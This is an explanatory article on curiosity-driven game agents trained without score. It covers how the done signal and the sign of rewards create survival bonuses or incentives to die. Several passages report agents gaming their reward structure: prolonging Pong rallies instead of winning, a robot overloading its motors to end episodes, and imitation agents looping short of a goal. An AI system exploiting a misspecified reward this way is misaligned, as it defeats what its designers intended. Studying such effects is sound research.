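# Death avoidance in reward-free curiosity agents and how episode ends reveal the task

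## What does it mean to train a game agent on curiosity alone?

Curiosity-driven learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. A person normally chooses the reward, which in a video game is usually the score. A curiosity-driven program computes its own reward, which is high when something happens that it failed to predict. In 2017 and 2018, researchers trained such programs on video games without giving them the score, and many of the programs scored well anyway. One explanation is that exploring a game and playing it well are often the same thing. Another is that a player who dies usually goes back to the start, and a program that learns only to stay alive will often collect points along the way. Telling these explanations apart depends on technical details of how the learning algorithm treats the end of a game.

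### Rewards, returns and values

Murphy (2025) defines the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*. The learning program is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen image, and chooses an action, such as a joystick movement. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. The environment responds with a new observation and, in the usual setting, a numerical reward.

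The agent's aim is a large total over time, called the return. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return from now on is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, they contribute 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62 to the return. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, a γ of 0.99, common for Atari games, gives the agent a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

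The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it keeps to its policy. Algorithms use it because waiting for all future rewards is slow. They take a few real rewards, then add the discounted estimated value of the state they have reached in place of all later rewards, which is called bootstrapping. If the estimated value after the third reward in the example is 10, the algorithm adds 0.729 × 10, and the return becomes 9.91.

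If the game ended at the third reward, however, there is no future reward to estimate. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for the widely used Gymnasium library of environments, states that an algorithm does not bootstrap from a terminal state. The return stays at 2.62. A single yes-or-no flag therefore determines whether the algorithm credits the agent's last few actions with 2.62 or 9.91.

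### Episodes, lives and "game over"

The environment sends that flag, called the done signal, to the learning algorithm when an episode, or one run of the game, ends. Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement learning problems. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) defines an episode as starting on the first frame after a reset, which returns the game to a starting state, and finishing when the game ends. The reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous frame.

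The done signal and the reset normally arrive together, but the done signal changes how the return is calculated, while the reset changes what the agent observes next. An experimenter can use either one without the other, and much of the evidence on curiosity and death depends on this distinction.

When a time limit stops a run that could have continued, the learning algorithm should still bootstrap from the last state's estimated value, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. Versions of Gym before 0.26 reported deaths and time limits through the same done signal, and code written for them often treated a time limit as though the agent had died.

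Lives complicate the question of when an episode ends. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and has five lives, according to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page. Some researchers end an episode whenever the ball slips past the paddle, and others only when the fifth life is gone. The developers of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large fraction of Atari games, ended training episodes at every lost life but evaluated the agent on whole games. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes ending training episodes this way as essential to DQN's performance, and warns that it gives the agent "strong additional information" that would not be available in settings such as real-world robotics.

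Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommended ending episodes only at "game over", because the life counter is game-specific information and its usefulness is questionable. Using the counter can teach an agent to avoid death, but it can also hurt performance. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for this kind of research, includes plots showing that ending episodes at a lost life improves results in some simpler games. It hurts in others, the paper explains, because the agent cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. Current software still differs on this choice. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* documentation says episodes end at each lost life by default, while in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* they do not.

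The Stable-Baselines3 version also separates the done signal from the reset. The wrapper sends a done signal whenever the agent loses a life, but it restarts the game only once all the lives are gone. In Breakout, missing the ball cuts off the agent's return at that point, but if the agent has lives left, it continues with the same half-demolished wall.

All these agents learned from the score. If a death signal could help even them, it could plausibly be more useful to an agent that has no score.

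### Why leave out the score?

A game's score is an extrinsic reward, which the environment's designer defines. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself. Researchers had long used intrinsic rewards as a supplement, to keep an agent exploring between rare extrinsic ones. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the extrinsic reward in most of their experiments, across 54 environments.

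One reason to train an agent on curiosity alone is practical. It is difficult to write a reward that guides an agent at every step, and each new environment needs its own. An agent that could learn without one could practise in the many environments for which nobody has written a reward, then learn a particular task faster. Another reason comes from developmental psychology, where babies seem to explore without a goal and pick up skills that become useful later.

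Experimenters still record the game's score as a measurement, but they keep it out of training. The score is convenient because it comes with the game, and because an outside party designed it, nobody can accuse the experimenters of choosing it to flatter the agent. But it is a poor measure of exploration. Burda and colleagues call it "just a proxy", because a game's rewards might have nothing to do with where curiosity leads. Machado and colleagues raise a related concern about scores in general, that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting the same small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game.

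### Prediction error as a reward

The curiosity reward in these experiments needs two neural networks. Write xₜ for the observation at step t and aₜ for the action. One network, φ, turns an observation into a list of numbers called features. The other, f, takes the current observation and action and predicts the features of the next observation. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

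rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The reward is the sum of the squared differences between each feature f predicts and its actual value. If f predicts (0.5, 0.2) and the features turn out to be (0.9, 0.5), the reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

The curiosity reward is a sum of squared prediction errors, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the prediction is perfect. Burda and colleagues derive it from a more general quantity, the surprisal −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ), which is large when the model gave the outcome a low probability. For a Gaussian model with fixed variance, the surprisal is the squared error multiplied by one constant, plus another constant. The curiosity reward leaves both constants out. The added constant is negative when the variance is small enough, so the full surprisal can fall below zero, and whether rewards can be negative matters a good deal once episodes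 have ends.

The reward shrinks with familiarity because the researchers keep training f on the agent's own experience to reduce the same squared error that serves as the reward. If further training moves the prediction in the example to (0.8, 0.4), the reward for the same event drops from 0.25 to 0.02. The agent can then get more reward in places it has visited less or where events are more complicated. Burda and colleagues also divide the reward by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of rewards varies, which keeps the reward's scale roughly steady during learning without changing its sign.

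Repeated visits lower the prediction error only where there is something to learn. If a television in the environment shows random noise, f can never predict the next picture, so the error stays high however often the agent returns.

The choice of φ determines which surprises earn the agent reward. Burda and colleagues compare four feature spaces by three properties, and the table shows their ratings. A stable feature space does not change during training, a compact one has few dimensions and filters out irrelevant detail, and a sufficient one keeps everything important.

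| Feature space | What φ does | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Leaves the picture as it is, so φ(x) = x | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features | Passes the picture through a network whose random weights never change | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse dynamics features | Uses a network that learns to infer an action from the observations before and after it | No | Yes | Maybe |
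| Variational autoencoder | Uses a network that learns to compress pictures into short codes from which it can rebuild them | No | Yes | Yes |

### The first small experiments

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) introduced inverse dynamics features to this line of work in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. They reasoned that training a network only to infer the agent's action does not push it to encode things that neither affect the agent nor are affected by it, such as leaves moving in a breeze. They tested the method in two games, with some runs in each using no extrinsic reward.

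The first was a navigation task in the 3D shooter Doom, on a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. An episode ended when the agent found a vest or after 2,100 steps. Agents trained on curiosity alone learned to follow corridors and pass between rooms. They crossed the entire map many times, although the farthest rooms were more than 250 steps away even by the best route. Agents that acted at random often got stuck against a wall.

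In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the curious agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies without being rewarded for either. Pathak and colleagues suggest this may be because an agent that gets killed sees only a small part of the game, and its curiosity about that part runs out. The agent got no further than a pit 38% of the way through the level, which Mario can clear only with a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

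Pathak and colleagues do not say how the learning algorithm treated Mario's death. They write that an agent that falls into the pit dies, "receiving no further rewards from the environment", which fits a return cut off at death but could also simply describe the game. Their code offers a better clue. In the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, they credit the open-source universe-starter-agent as the basis for their version of A3C, the algorithm that trained the policy and value function. In that program's main file, *a3c.py*, the value of everything after a stretch of play starts at zero, and the code replaces the zero with an estimate only if the episode has not ended. Reaching a time limit has the same effect as dying.

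Pathak and colleagues did modify the program, so this evidence is indirect. In *Require HEAD version of universe*, a discussion on the project's code page, one of the developers describes tuning the network architecture, the way the loss is averaged and settings such as the learning rate, but does not mention any change to episode ends. A year later Burda and colleagues, who included three of the four people behind the 2017 experiments, wrote that previous work without extrinsic rewards had neglected the issue. The Mario agent's returns therefore most likely stopped at death.

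If the 2017 runs counted no reward after death, the agent had two reasons to avoid enemies. Dying sent it back to a stretch of the level it could already predict, which is close to the reason Pathak and colleagues give. Dying also cut off all future curiosity reward, and since that reward is never negative, staying alive could still add to the total even where little was left to discover. We cannot separate these two effects using the 2017 runs.

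The Doom task shows that the second effect does not always favour good play. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, a vest, so a curious agent whose returns stop there gets more reward by avoiding it. In most Atari games the episode ends when the player has failed, so the same incentive pushes the agent towards what the designer wanted. Burda and colleagues say the done signal can "leak information about the true reward function", so an agent trained without the score may still learn indirectly much of what the score rewards.

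## What did the large study of curiosity without reward find?

The 2017 experiments covered only two games, and the agents' returns had probably stopped at death. In August 2018, Burda and colleagues addressed both problems by training curious agents in 54 environments and withholding the done signal along with the score. The agents outscored a random player in about 70% of the Atari games and scored below it in a few. In Pong, they learned to keep the ball in play instead of winning.

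### The environments and the training

Of the 54 environments, 48 were Atari games. The others were Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which the agent controls both paddles, two simulated robot tasks from the Roboschool software, and two 3D mazes made with the Unity game engine. The score is not a sensible measure of progress in every environment, so the researchers used several measures.

| Environment | Number | Copies running in parallel | Measure of progress |
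|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 48 | 128 | Game score, and episode length in eight games |
| Super Mario Bros. | 1 | 128 or 2,048 | Game reward and levels discovered |
| Two-player Pong | 1 | 128 | Episode length |
| Roboschool robots | 2 | 32 | Ball bounces in one task, video in the other |
| Unity mazes | 2 | 32 | Reaching the goal room |

The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO). An agent plays for a while with its current policy, then PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the value function predicted, while limiting how far the policy can shift in one update. In the Atari games, each of the 128 copies played 128 steps between updates, so each update used 16,384 steps of play. Burda and colleagues report that running more copies made learning much more stable. Unless they say otherwise, their curves average three runs that differ only in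 the random seed.

The agent saw the last four screens in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Many Atari games display the score on the screen, so the agent could see it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a later post by two of the researchers, explains that a change in the score could earn the agent curiosity reward only if the score was on the screen and the change was hard to predict.

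The environment had to supply only the observation. The games still ended and restarted, but the algorithm treated the next game's opening screen like any other next observation and bootstrapped from its estimated value. The agent therefore learned from non-episodic returns, which continue through death and reset. Burda and colleagues describe death as "just another transition", which the agent should avoid only if it is boring.

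Ignoring the done signal takes very little code. The program for *Dynamic Bottleneck*, a 2021 project on exploration, appears to build on the 2018 program, since it can also set up Mario, two-player Pong and the Roboschool version of Pong. The program records every done signal and uses these signals to log final scores. A setting called "use_news" determines whether they also count when the program calculates returns. The setting is off by default, so the calculation replaces every done signal with a zero, as though the game had continued.

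The same program does not end an Atari episode when the agent loses a life, but it does stop an episode after 4,500 steps. Each step lasts four frames, so the limit is about five minutes of play at 60 frames per second. With the done signal off, an agent that survives until the time limit sees the same sudden return to the opening screen as one that has just died.

### Scores on the Atari games

Before running all 48 games, Burda and colleagues compared the four feature spaces on eight of them and on Mario. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. The variational autoencoder did no better than random or inverse dynamics features, and its results were less stable. The researchers used only random and inverse dynamics features for the full set.

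In most games, the score rose during training. Burda and colleagues give two pairs of figures for how often a curious agent beat a random one. In the main text, agents with inverse dynamics features collect more game reward than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features do so in 70%. In the caption to the graphs of all 48 games, the figures are 71% and 67%, and these apply to most of training. The main text doesn't specify a stage of training for its higher figures. Out of 48 games, 75% is 36 and 71% is 34, so the figures differ by only about two games for each kind of feature.

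Inverse dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games, or about 26 of the 48. An untrained network was therefore nearly as useful for curiosity as one that had learned which parts of the picture relate to the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues suggest that popular video-game benchmarks may be less visually complex than researchers had assumed.

A random agent is easy to beat, however. The percentages count a narrow win the same as a large one, and with three runs per game, a small margin could be due to luck. Burda and colleagues describe some of the scores as comparable to those of agents that learn from the score, but they do not compare the two kinds of agent across the 48 games.

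Bowling is the most striking individual case. OpenAI reports that the curious agent played better than agents that learned directly from a clipped version of the score, in which large gains count no more than small ones. The researchers think the agent pursued strikes because the game's designers made the scoreboard flash after each one, and the agent found the flashing hard to predict.

In Breakout, breaking bricks changes the image on the screen. The agent's curiosity reward jumped early in training when it saw a new arrangement of bricks, and again when it first cleared the level after several hours. Burda and colleagues suspect that curious agents score well in so many games because designers guide players by steadily showing them new things.

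The curious agent failed to beat the random one in 12 to 16 of the 48 games, depending on the features and on which pair of percentages one uses. Burda and colleagues name Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples of poor performance and say that a curious agent can do worse than a random one. They suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore inefficiently, but they do not say which reason applies to which game.

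The study reports that in some games the agent even "seems to minimize the return". Neither of the reasons it gives fully accounts for this. If the score were unrelated to the agent's curiosity, or if the agent had failed to learn, its score would probably be close to the random agent's. A score that keeps falling below that level suggests that the most surprising parts of the game are away from the points, so the agent gives up points as it gets better at finding surprises.

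### Eleven levels of Mario

The 2017 agent never got past a pit in the first level of Super Mario Bros. With PPO and about 100 times as much training, the 2018 agent passed several levels. In a larger run, with 2,048 parallel games instead of 128, an agent using random features discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

The graph comparing the two sizes measures training in updates to the network. With 2,048 copies, each update uses 16 times as much play, so the larger run had far more experience at every point on the graph. Burda and colleagues state that they are not making a claim about how efficiently the agent uses its experience. They conclude that a purely curious agent should improve as the underlying learning algorithm does.

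Mario suits curiosity-driven agents unusually well. An agent cannot predict the details of an area it has never seen, so it earns reward by moving forward, which is also the aim of the game. Mario also has to stay alive to reach new areas. The count of 11 levels shows that the agent moved forward and stayed alive, but not how much of its progress came from seeking new areas and how much from avoiding a return to old ones.

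Burda and colleagues also tested whether what the agents learned on one level helped them on others. They trained agents on Level 1-1, moved them to another level and compared them with agents that started there from scratch. Curiosity was the only reward throughout. On Level 1-2, which has different enemies and a different layout but a similar colour scheme, the earlier training helped both the agents with random features and those with inverse dynamics features. On Level 1-3, where the colours change from day to night, it helped only the agents with inverse dynamics features. The agents had evidently learned more than the layout of one level, though those with random features depended heavily on how the game looked.

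### Robots and mazes

One Roboschool task was a form of juggling with one paddle and two balls. The agent could push the paddle in two dimensions, with five settings for each, for a total of 25 actions. It learned to intercept and hit balls that came into its area. In the other task, it controlled the eight joints of a simulated four-legged "ant" on a track. The built-in reward measures progress along the track, so it is a poor measure of a curious agent, which is free to wander in any direction. Burda and colleagues rely instead on a video, in which they see something like walking.

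The maze results in the paper come from agents that did receive an extrinsic reward. Each maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, so they had no reward to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time.

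The second maze added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, so the agent could earn curiosity reward without going anywhere. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently with enough training. Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in the games, and they built the maze to demonstrate it.

### Long rallies in Pong

In ordinary Atari Pong, the opponent is a fixed program built into the game. Burda and colleagues wondered how much of their agent's behaviour depended on it, so they also trained a single network to control both paddles, choosing an action for each at every step. The score isn't a useful measure when one agent plays both sides, so they measured episode length instead.

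The rallies became longer and more numerous. Eventually the games lasted so long that they broke the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The curve of episode lengths jumps at that point.

Episodes also grew longer when the agent played Pong against the built-in opponent. The agent became good enough to keep the game going, but its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising the number of times the ball bounced rather than the game reward. A game of Pong ends when either side reaches 21 points, so winning every rally quickly also ends the episode early.

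An agent has a reason to prolong a game if its returns stop when the game ends. These agents' returns carried on into the next game, so something else must have made their games longer.

In the paper, the researchers describe the agent as maximising bounces. In the later post, OpenAI describes it slightly differently, as trying "to prolong the game rather than win". An agent that gets its curiosity reward from the moving ball would play long games as a side effect, even if it lost no reward when the game ended. An agent that loses reward whenever the game restarts would have a reason to delay the restart. Episodes get longer in both cases, so the Pong results don't show which description is right.

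### The two claims about death

Burda and colleagues claim that the done signal leaks information about the task. They write that many Atari games "become too simple" if the signal is left in, and that an agent that receives 1 point for every step it stays alive can get a high score in games such as Breakout. They give this as a reason for leaving the signal out, but report no scores to support it.

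The other claim is that the agents avoid dying even without the end-of-episode signal, because death returns them to the beginning of the game, which they can already predict well. In Breakout, for instance, death brings back the full wall of bricks.

The claim that agents avoid death rests on observation. Burda and colleagues watched their agents play and plotted average episode length for eight Atari games and Mario. But an agent can live longer for reasons unrelated to the reset. In Breakout, hitting the ball breaks bricks and creates new patterns. An agent that learned to hit the ball to see those patterns would also lose fewer lives, even if it were not avoiding the restart.

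The paper includes no controlled test of either the reset or the done signal. A test of the reset would change where the agent restarts and keep everything else the same. If the agent avoids death because dying returns it to the familiar opening, it should avoid death less when it restarts somewhere unfamiliar. A test of the done signal would train the same curious agent with and without the signal.

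Burda and colleagues say they did use the done signal in the runs that combined curiosity with the game score. They tried this on five Atari games in which points are rare, using the score plus 0.01 times the curiosity reward as the reward. After 100 million frames, agents with the combined reward averaged higher than agents with the score alone in four of the five games. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the average rose from 1,783 to about 2,505, and one run explored 10 rooms. In Private Eye, the average fell from 5,020 to about 3,037.

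These averages are uncertain. In Venture, the score rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, as would happen if one of three runs scored about 1,250 and the other two scored nothing. Burda and colleagues see no large difference between the two rewards and say they did not tune the combination. These runs cannot show what the done signal does for a curious agent, because the agents were also learning from the score and there are no matching runs without the signal.

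There is no reported run in which an agent learned from curiosity alone with the done signal left in, even in the material that accompanies the paper. The code release from Burda and colleagues includes the raw scores behind one set of graphs, which covers eight Atari games and Mario, and all the agents in those graphs trained without the done signal. Their project page labels the videos of all 54 environments "no reward, only curiosity" and describes the agents as having no end-of-episode signal. To produce a run with the signal in the *Dynamic Bottleneck* program, a user would have to change "use_news" from 0 to 1.

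## How can the end of an episode reveal the game's objective?

Turning that setting on would change how the algorithm adds up the agent's prediction errors, but not the errors themselves. If the sum stops at death, a longer life adds more terms, so the agent gains by staying alive if those terms are positive and loses if they are negative.

### A reward that never changes

The effect is easiest to see without any curiosity. Suppose an agent receives the same reward c at every step and dies after T steps. Its episodic return, the discounted sum that stops at death, is

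G = c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c

Multiplying both sides by γ and subtracting the result cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves G − γG = c − γᵀc, and so

G = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Living one step longer adds γᵀc to the return, which always raises it if c is positive and lowers it if c is negative. The table gives the returns for γ = 0.99.

| Death comes after | Episodic return, c = 1 | Episodic return, c = −1 | Non-episodic return, c = 1 |
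|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.6 | −9.6 | 100 |
| 100 steps | 63.4 | −63.4 | 100 |
| Never | 100 | −100 | 100 |

An agent that gets a reward of 1 per step does best by never dying. If the reward is −1 per step, it does best by dying as soon as it can, as Burda and colleagues also point out.

In the last column, the agent keeps receiving a reward of 1 per step in every later game, so its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 no matter when it dies, and it has no reason to avoid dying.

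For a death after 10 steps, the two kinds of return differ by 90.4, which is the value of the next game, 100, discounted over 10 steps. Leaving the done signal in therefore acts as a penalty for dying, because the agent loses the value of everything that would have followed. If c is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus of the same size.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the agent can either collect 5 points and die at once, or live for 10 steps and collect nothing. The episodic returns are 5 and 0, so it should take the points. If the experimenter adds 1 to the reward at every step, the returns become 6 and 9.6, and the agent should live.

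Adding a constant b to every reward adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode that lasts T steps. This amount depends on T, so it can change which policy is best. The non-episodic return changes by b/(1 − γ) under every policy, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which shifting the rewards removes the task. An agent in a grid receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to take the shortest route. Subtracting the average reward turns every −1 into 0, which makes all policies equally good.

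Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, measured how shifting the reward affects learning. In one task, agents had to keep a simulated double pendulum upright for a reward that was normally positive, up to 10 per step. Kobayashi also trained agents with 10 subtracted from every reward, which made the rewards negative. In one simulator, agents using a version of the soft actor-critic algorithm averaged 8,662 on the original reward scale when trained with positive rewards and 36 when trained with negative ones. The shifted reward still favoured an upright pendulum at each step, but the agents trained on it had learned to fail early.

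Kobayashi then let the algorithm bootstrap from the state after a failure, as if the episode had continued. The average with negative rewards rose to 6,443. A second algorithm, based on PPO, gained little from the change, averaging 61 with negative rewards and only 1,031 with positive ones. This only approximates a test of non-episodic returns, because the agent never acted from the failed position and the algorithm had to estimate its value without data on what followed. An agent that continues into the next game learns what follows from experience.

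The same thing happened with a physical robot that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. Its reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if a motor drew too much current. When the value after failure was set to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible.

Adding a constant to every reward can make learning harder even when it doesn't change how policies rank. Naik and colleagues found that standard algorithms perform much worse after such a shift in tasks that never end. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to each reward raises every value by 100, and the algorithm has to learn this large shared amount as well as the small differences that matter for choosing actions. Subtracting the average reward solves the problem in such tasks, and *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports the same benefit for deep reinforcement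 learning.

### Death as a state with zero reward

The results so far use constant rewards and small examples. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves related results for a very general class of agents and environments. The agents choose the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it.

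In their framework, the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no further observation can take no further action. For a history h and an action a, the probability of death is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ μ(e | h, a)

where μ is the environment and the sum runs over every possible observation and reward, e.

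Another way to model death is as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same reward forever. Martin and colleagues prove that if that reward is zero, the two models are equivalent, meaning that every policy has the same value in both. The proof splits the expected return into rewards before and after death. Before death, the two environments give the agent the same rewards with the same probabilities. After death, the absorbing state adds only zeros to the return, which leaves it the same as in the model where rewards simply stop.

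When a learning algorithm receives a done signal, it replaces all later value with zero. Death therefore has a value of zero even if nobody assigns it a reward. The agent will prefer death if the alternatives are worth less than zero and avoid it if they are worth more.

Two further theorems make this precise for an agent that knows its true environment:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death.
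- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent will take such an action whenever one is available.

Both proofs use the fact that a fatal action has a value of exactly zero. In the first case, Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. That value must be positive, so the agent prefers that action to death. In the second case, every action that avoids certain death has a negative value, so death is the best option.

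The assumption that the alternative is nonzero matters for curiosity because if an agent could predict everything perfectly, its curiosity rewards would all be zero and would not favor staying alive.

The theorems also don't cover deaths that are merely likely. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can take a safe action for a reward of 1, or a risky action that has a reward of 2 but a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the chance of death were 10%, the risky policy would be worth about 1.64, so an agent with positive rewards can still choose to risk death. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the original example makes the safe policy worth −2 and the risky policy worth −1/3,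 so the risky policy becomes better.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should count as death. It could instead mean that the agent's model has nothing to predict. This is a serious question for AIXI, but it doesn't affect the argument about games, where the done signal marks the end explicitly.

A more important difference is that AIXI can never learn from its own death. Each risk it survives raises the probability it assigns to its surroundings being safe, because its data never include the cases in which it died. A game-playing agent can die thousands of times because the game resets, and each death gives its algorithm another example in which the return stopped. It can therefore learn the survival bonus by trial and error.

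### Why curiosity favours survival

Since curiosity rewards are never negative, an agent trained on them with episodic returns always has a survival bonus unless its predictions are perfect.

Suppose the curiosity reward averages 0.5 per step. Variation around that average steers the agent towards what it cannot yet predict. The average acts like a constant reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, it makes a life of 100 steps worth about 31.7 and a life of 10 steps about 4.8, so an agent that found every part of the game equally surprising would still learn to stay alive.

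A large enough surprise can outweigh the bonus for staying alive. With γ = 0.99, an endless series of small surprises worth 0.1 per step has a discounted value of 10, so an event that gives a reward of 50 and kills the agent is worth more.

The bonus also depends on a constant that the squared error leaves out. For a single feature and a Gaussian model with a variance of 0.01, the full surprisal is 50 times the squared error, minus about 1.38, so it is negative for any squared error below about 0.028. An agent rewarded with the full surprisal would rank individual events in the same order as one rewarded with the squared error. But with episodic returns, it would have a reason to die once its surroundings became familiar.

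Burda and colleagues divide each reward by a standard deviation, but this doesn't remove the bonus for staying alive. Dividing rewards of 1, 2 and 3 by 2, for example, gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are all still positive, while death is still worth zero. Division may even help preserve the bonus, because the divisor also tends to fall as the agent's prediction errors shrink.

Subtracting the mean would instead turn the three rewards into −1, 0 and 1, so a run of unusually predictable events would count against staying alive. Kobayashi argues that a value of zero after an episode ends is neutral only if the rewards average zero. Curiosity rewards average more than zero, and dividing them by a positive number keeps their average above zero.

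Burda and colleagues do subtract a mean later, when the survival bonus is already in the returns. Before each update, they shift and scale the advantages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An advantage estimates how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted. Suppose that from the same state, one action leads to death and a return of 1, and another leads to survival and a return of 60. Subtracting the same number from both leaves a gap of 59, so PPO still learns to favour survival.

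### What the choice of ending gives away

A survival bonus raises the score only if staying alive is part of playing well. In most Atari games it is, because the designers chose to end the game when the player failed. They could have ended it after a fixed time or when the player collected enough treasure. An agent that receives the done signal can therefore learn some of the events the designer counted as failures, even if it never receives a point.

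The documentation for imitation, a software library for training agents from human demonstrations or preferences, gives two examples. In CartPole, an episode ends when a pole falls over. In MountainCar, it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. To infer the reward in either task, an algorithm needs to learn only "a single bit: the sign of the reward". Any constant positive reward makes the agent keep the pole up, and any constant negative reward gives it a reason to get the car up the hill quickly.

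The done signal alone doesn't reveal whether an ending is good or bad. Because the curiosity reward is always positive, the agent in effect always assumes that endings are bad. This assumption happens to be right for most Atari games.

Researchers had run into this problem before the 2018 curiosity study. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), agents learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The researchers found that episode ends gave the agent information about the task even when it could not observe the reward, and called them a "subtle source of supervision". In the robot tasks, they replaced the endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and episode ends from the agent but still reset the game.

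In some runs, a program with access to the score replaced the human judges. Its feedback included a penalty in place of each episode end, except in Pong. The researchers do not explain the exception, but a Pong player already loses a point each time it misses the ball, so the end of the game adds little information.

Agents that learn from the score also receive the same information. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) say in *Observe and Look Further* that the common practice of ending training episodes at each lost life makes an agent risk-averse, because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. This explanation assumes that the agent can expect a positive score if it plays on. In a game where a weak player mostly loses points, a value of 0 would be better than what such a player could expect from playing on.

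Some researchers deliberately use episode ends to give an agent information about its task. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) treats a person's decision to stop an agent as an efficient way to express preferences that would be hard to write as a reward.

### When success ends the episode

If reaching the goal ends the episode, a survival bonus conflicts with the task, as with the vest in the 2017 Doom experiment. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) calculate when this conflict matters. Suppose an expert reaches a goal in p steps, and an agent earns R for each step that matches the expert's and 0 for any other. An agent that copies every step gets a return of R(1 − γᵖ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

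The agent could instead stop just short of the goal and alternate between a wrong move and a right one forever. It gives up the reward for the final step, γᵖ⁻¹R, and gains γᵖR/(1 − γ²) from the loop. Looping is at least as good when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ above about 0.618. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a 10-step route, finishing is worth 9.6 and looping about 54.

Jena and colleagues also trained agents in five small gridworlds. They normally computed the reward from the output of a discriminator, a network that scores how closely an agent's behaviour resembles an expert's. To isolate the effect of the reward's sign, they fixed this output at 0.5, so the agent received the same reward at every step whatever it did, either +0.69 or −0.69. The table shows how often the trained agents completed each task.

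| Gridworld | What ends the episode | Success with positive reward | Success with negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching a goal behind a locked door | 0% | 25% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, of which only the red one counts | 0% | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, which counts only if the red one is already open | 0% | 0% |
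| DistShift | Touching the goal or lava | 0% | 65% |

The agent failed in every environment with the positive reward. With the negative reward, it solved Empty, where the only way to end the episode was to finish the task, but it was less reliable where it could also end the episode by failing. In RedBlueDoors, the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door straight away, which fails the task. DoorKey has no such shortcut, yet the agent succeeded only a quarter of the time, probably because it had to find a key and open a door before it could discover that the episode could end.

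The conflict persists even when the reward contains useful information. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tried to train a simulated robot arm to reach for blocks and push them together, using 600 human demonstrations. The arm failed completely when the reward was always positive and the value after the episode ended was zero. Under these conditions, an agent can collect more reward by staying close to the states in the demonstrations than by finishing the task. In a task where falling over ends the episode, the same reward formula gave good results even with an untrained discriminator.

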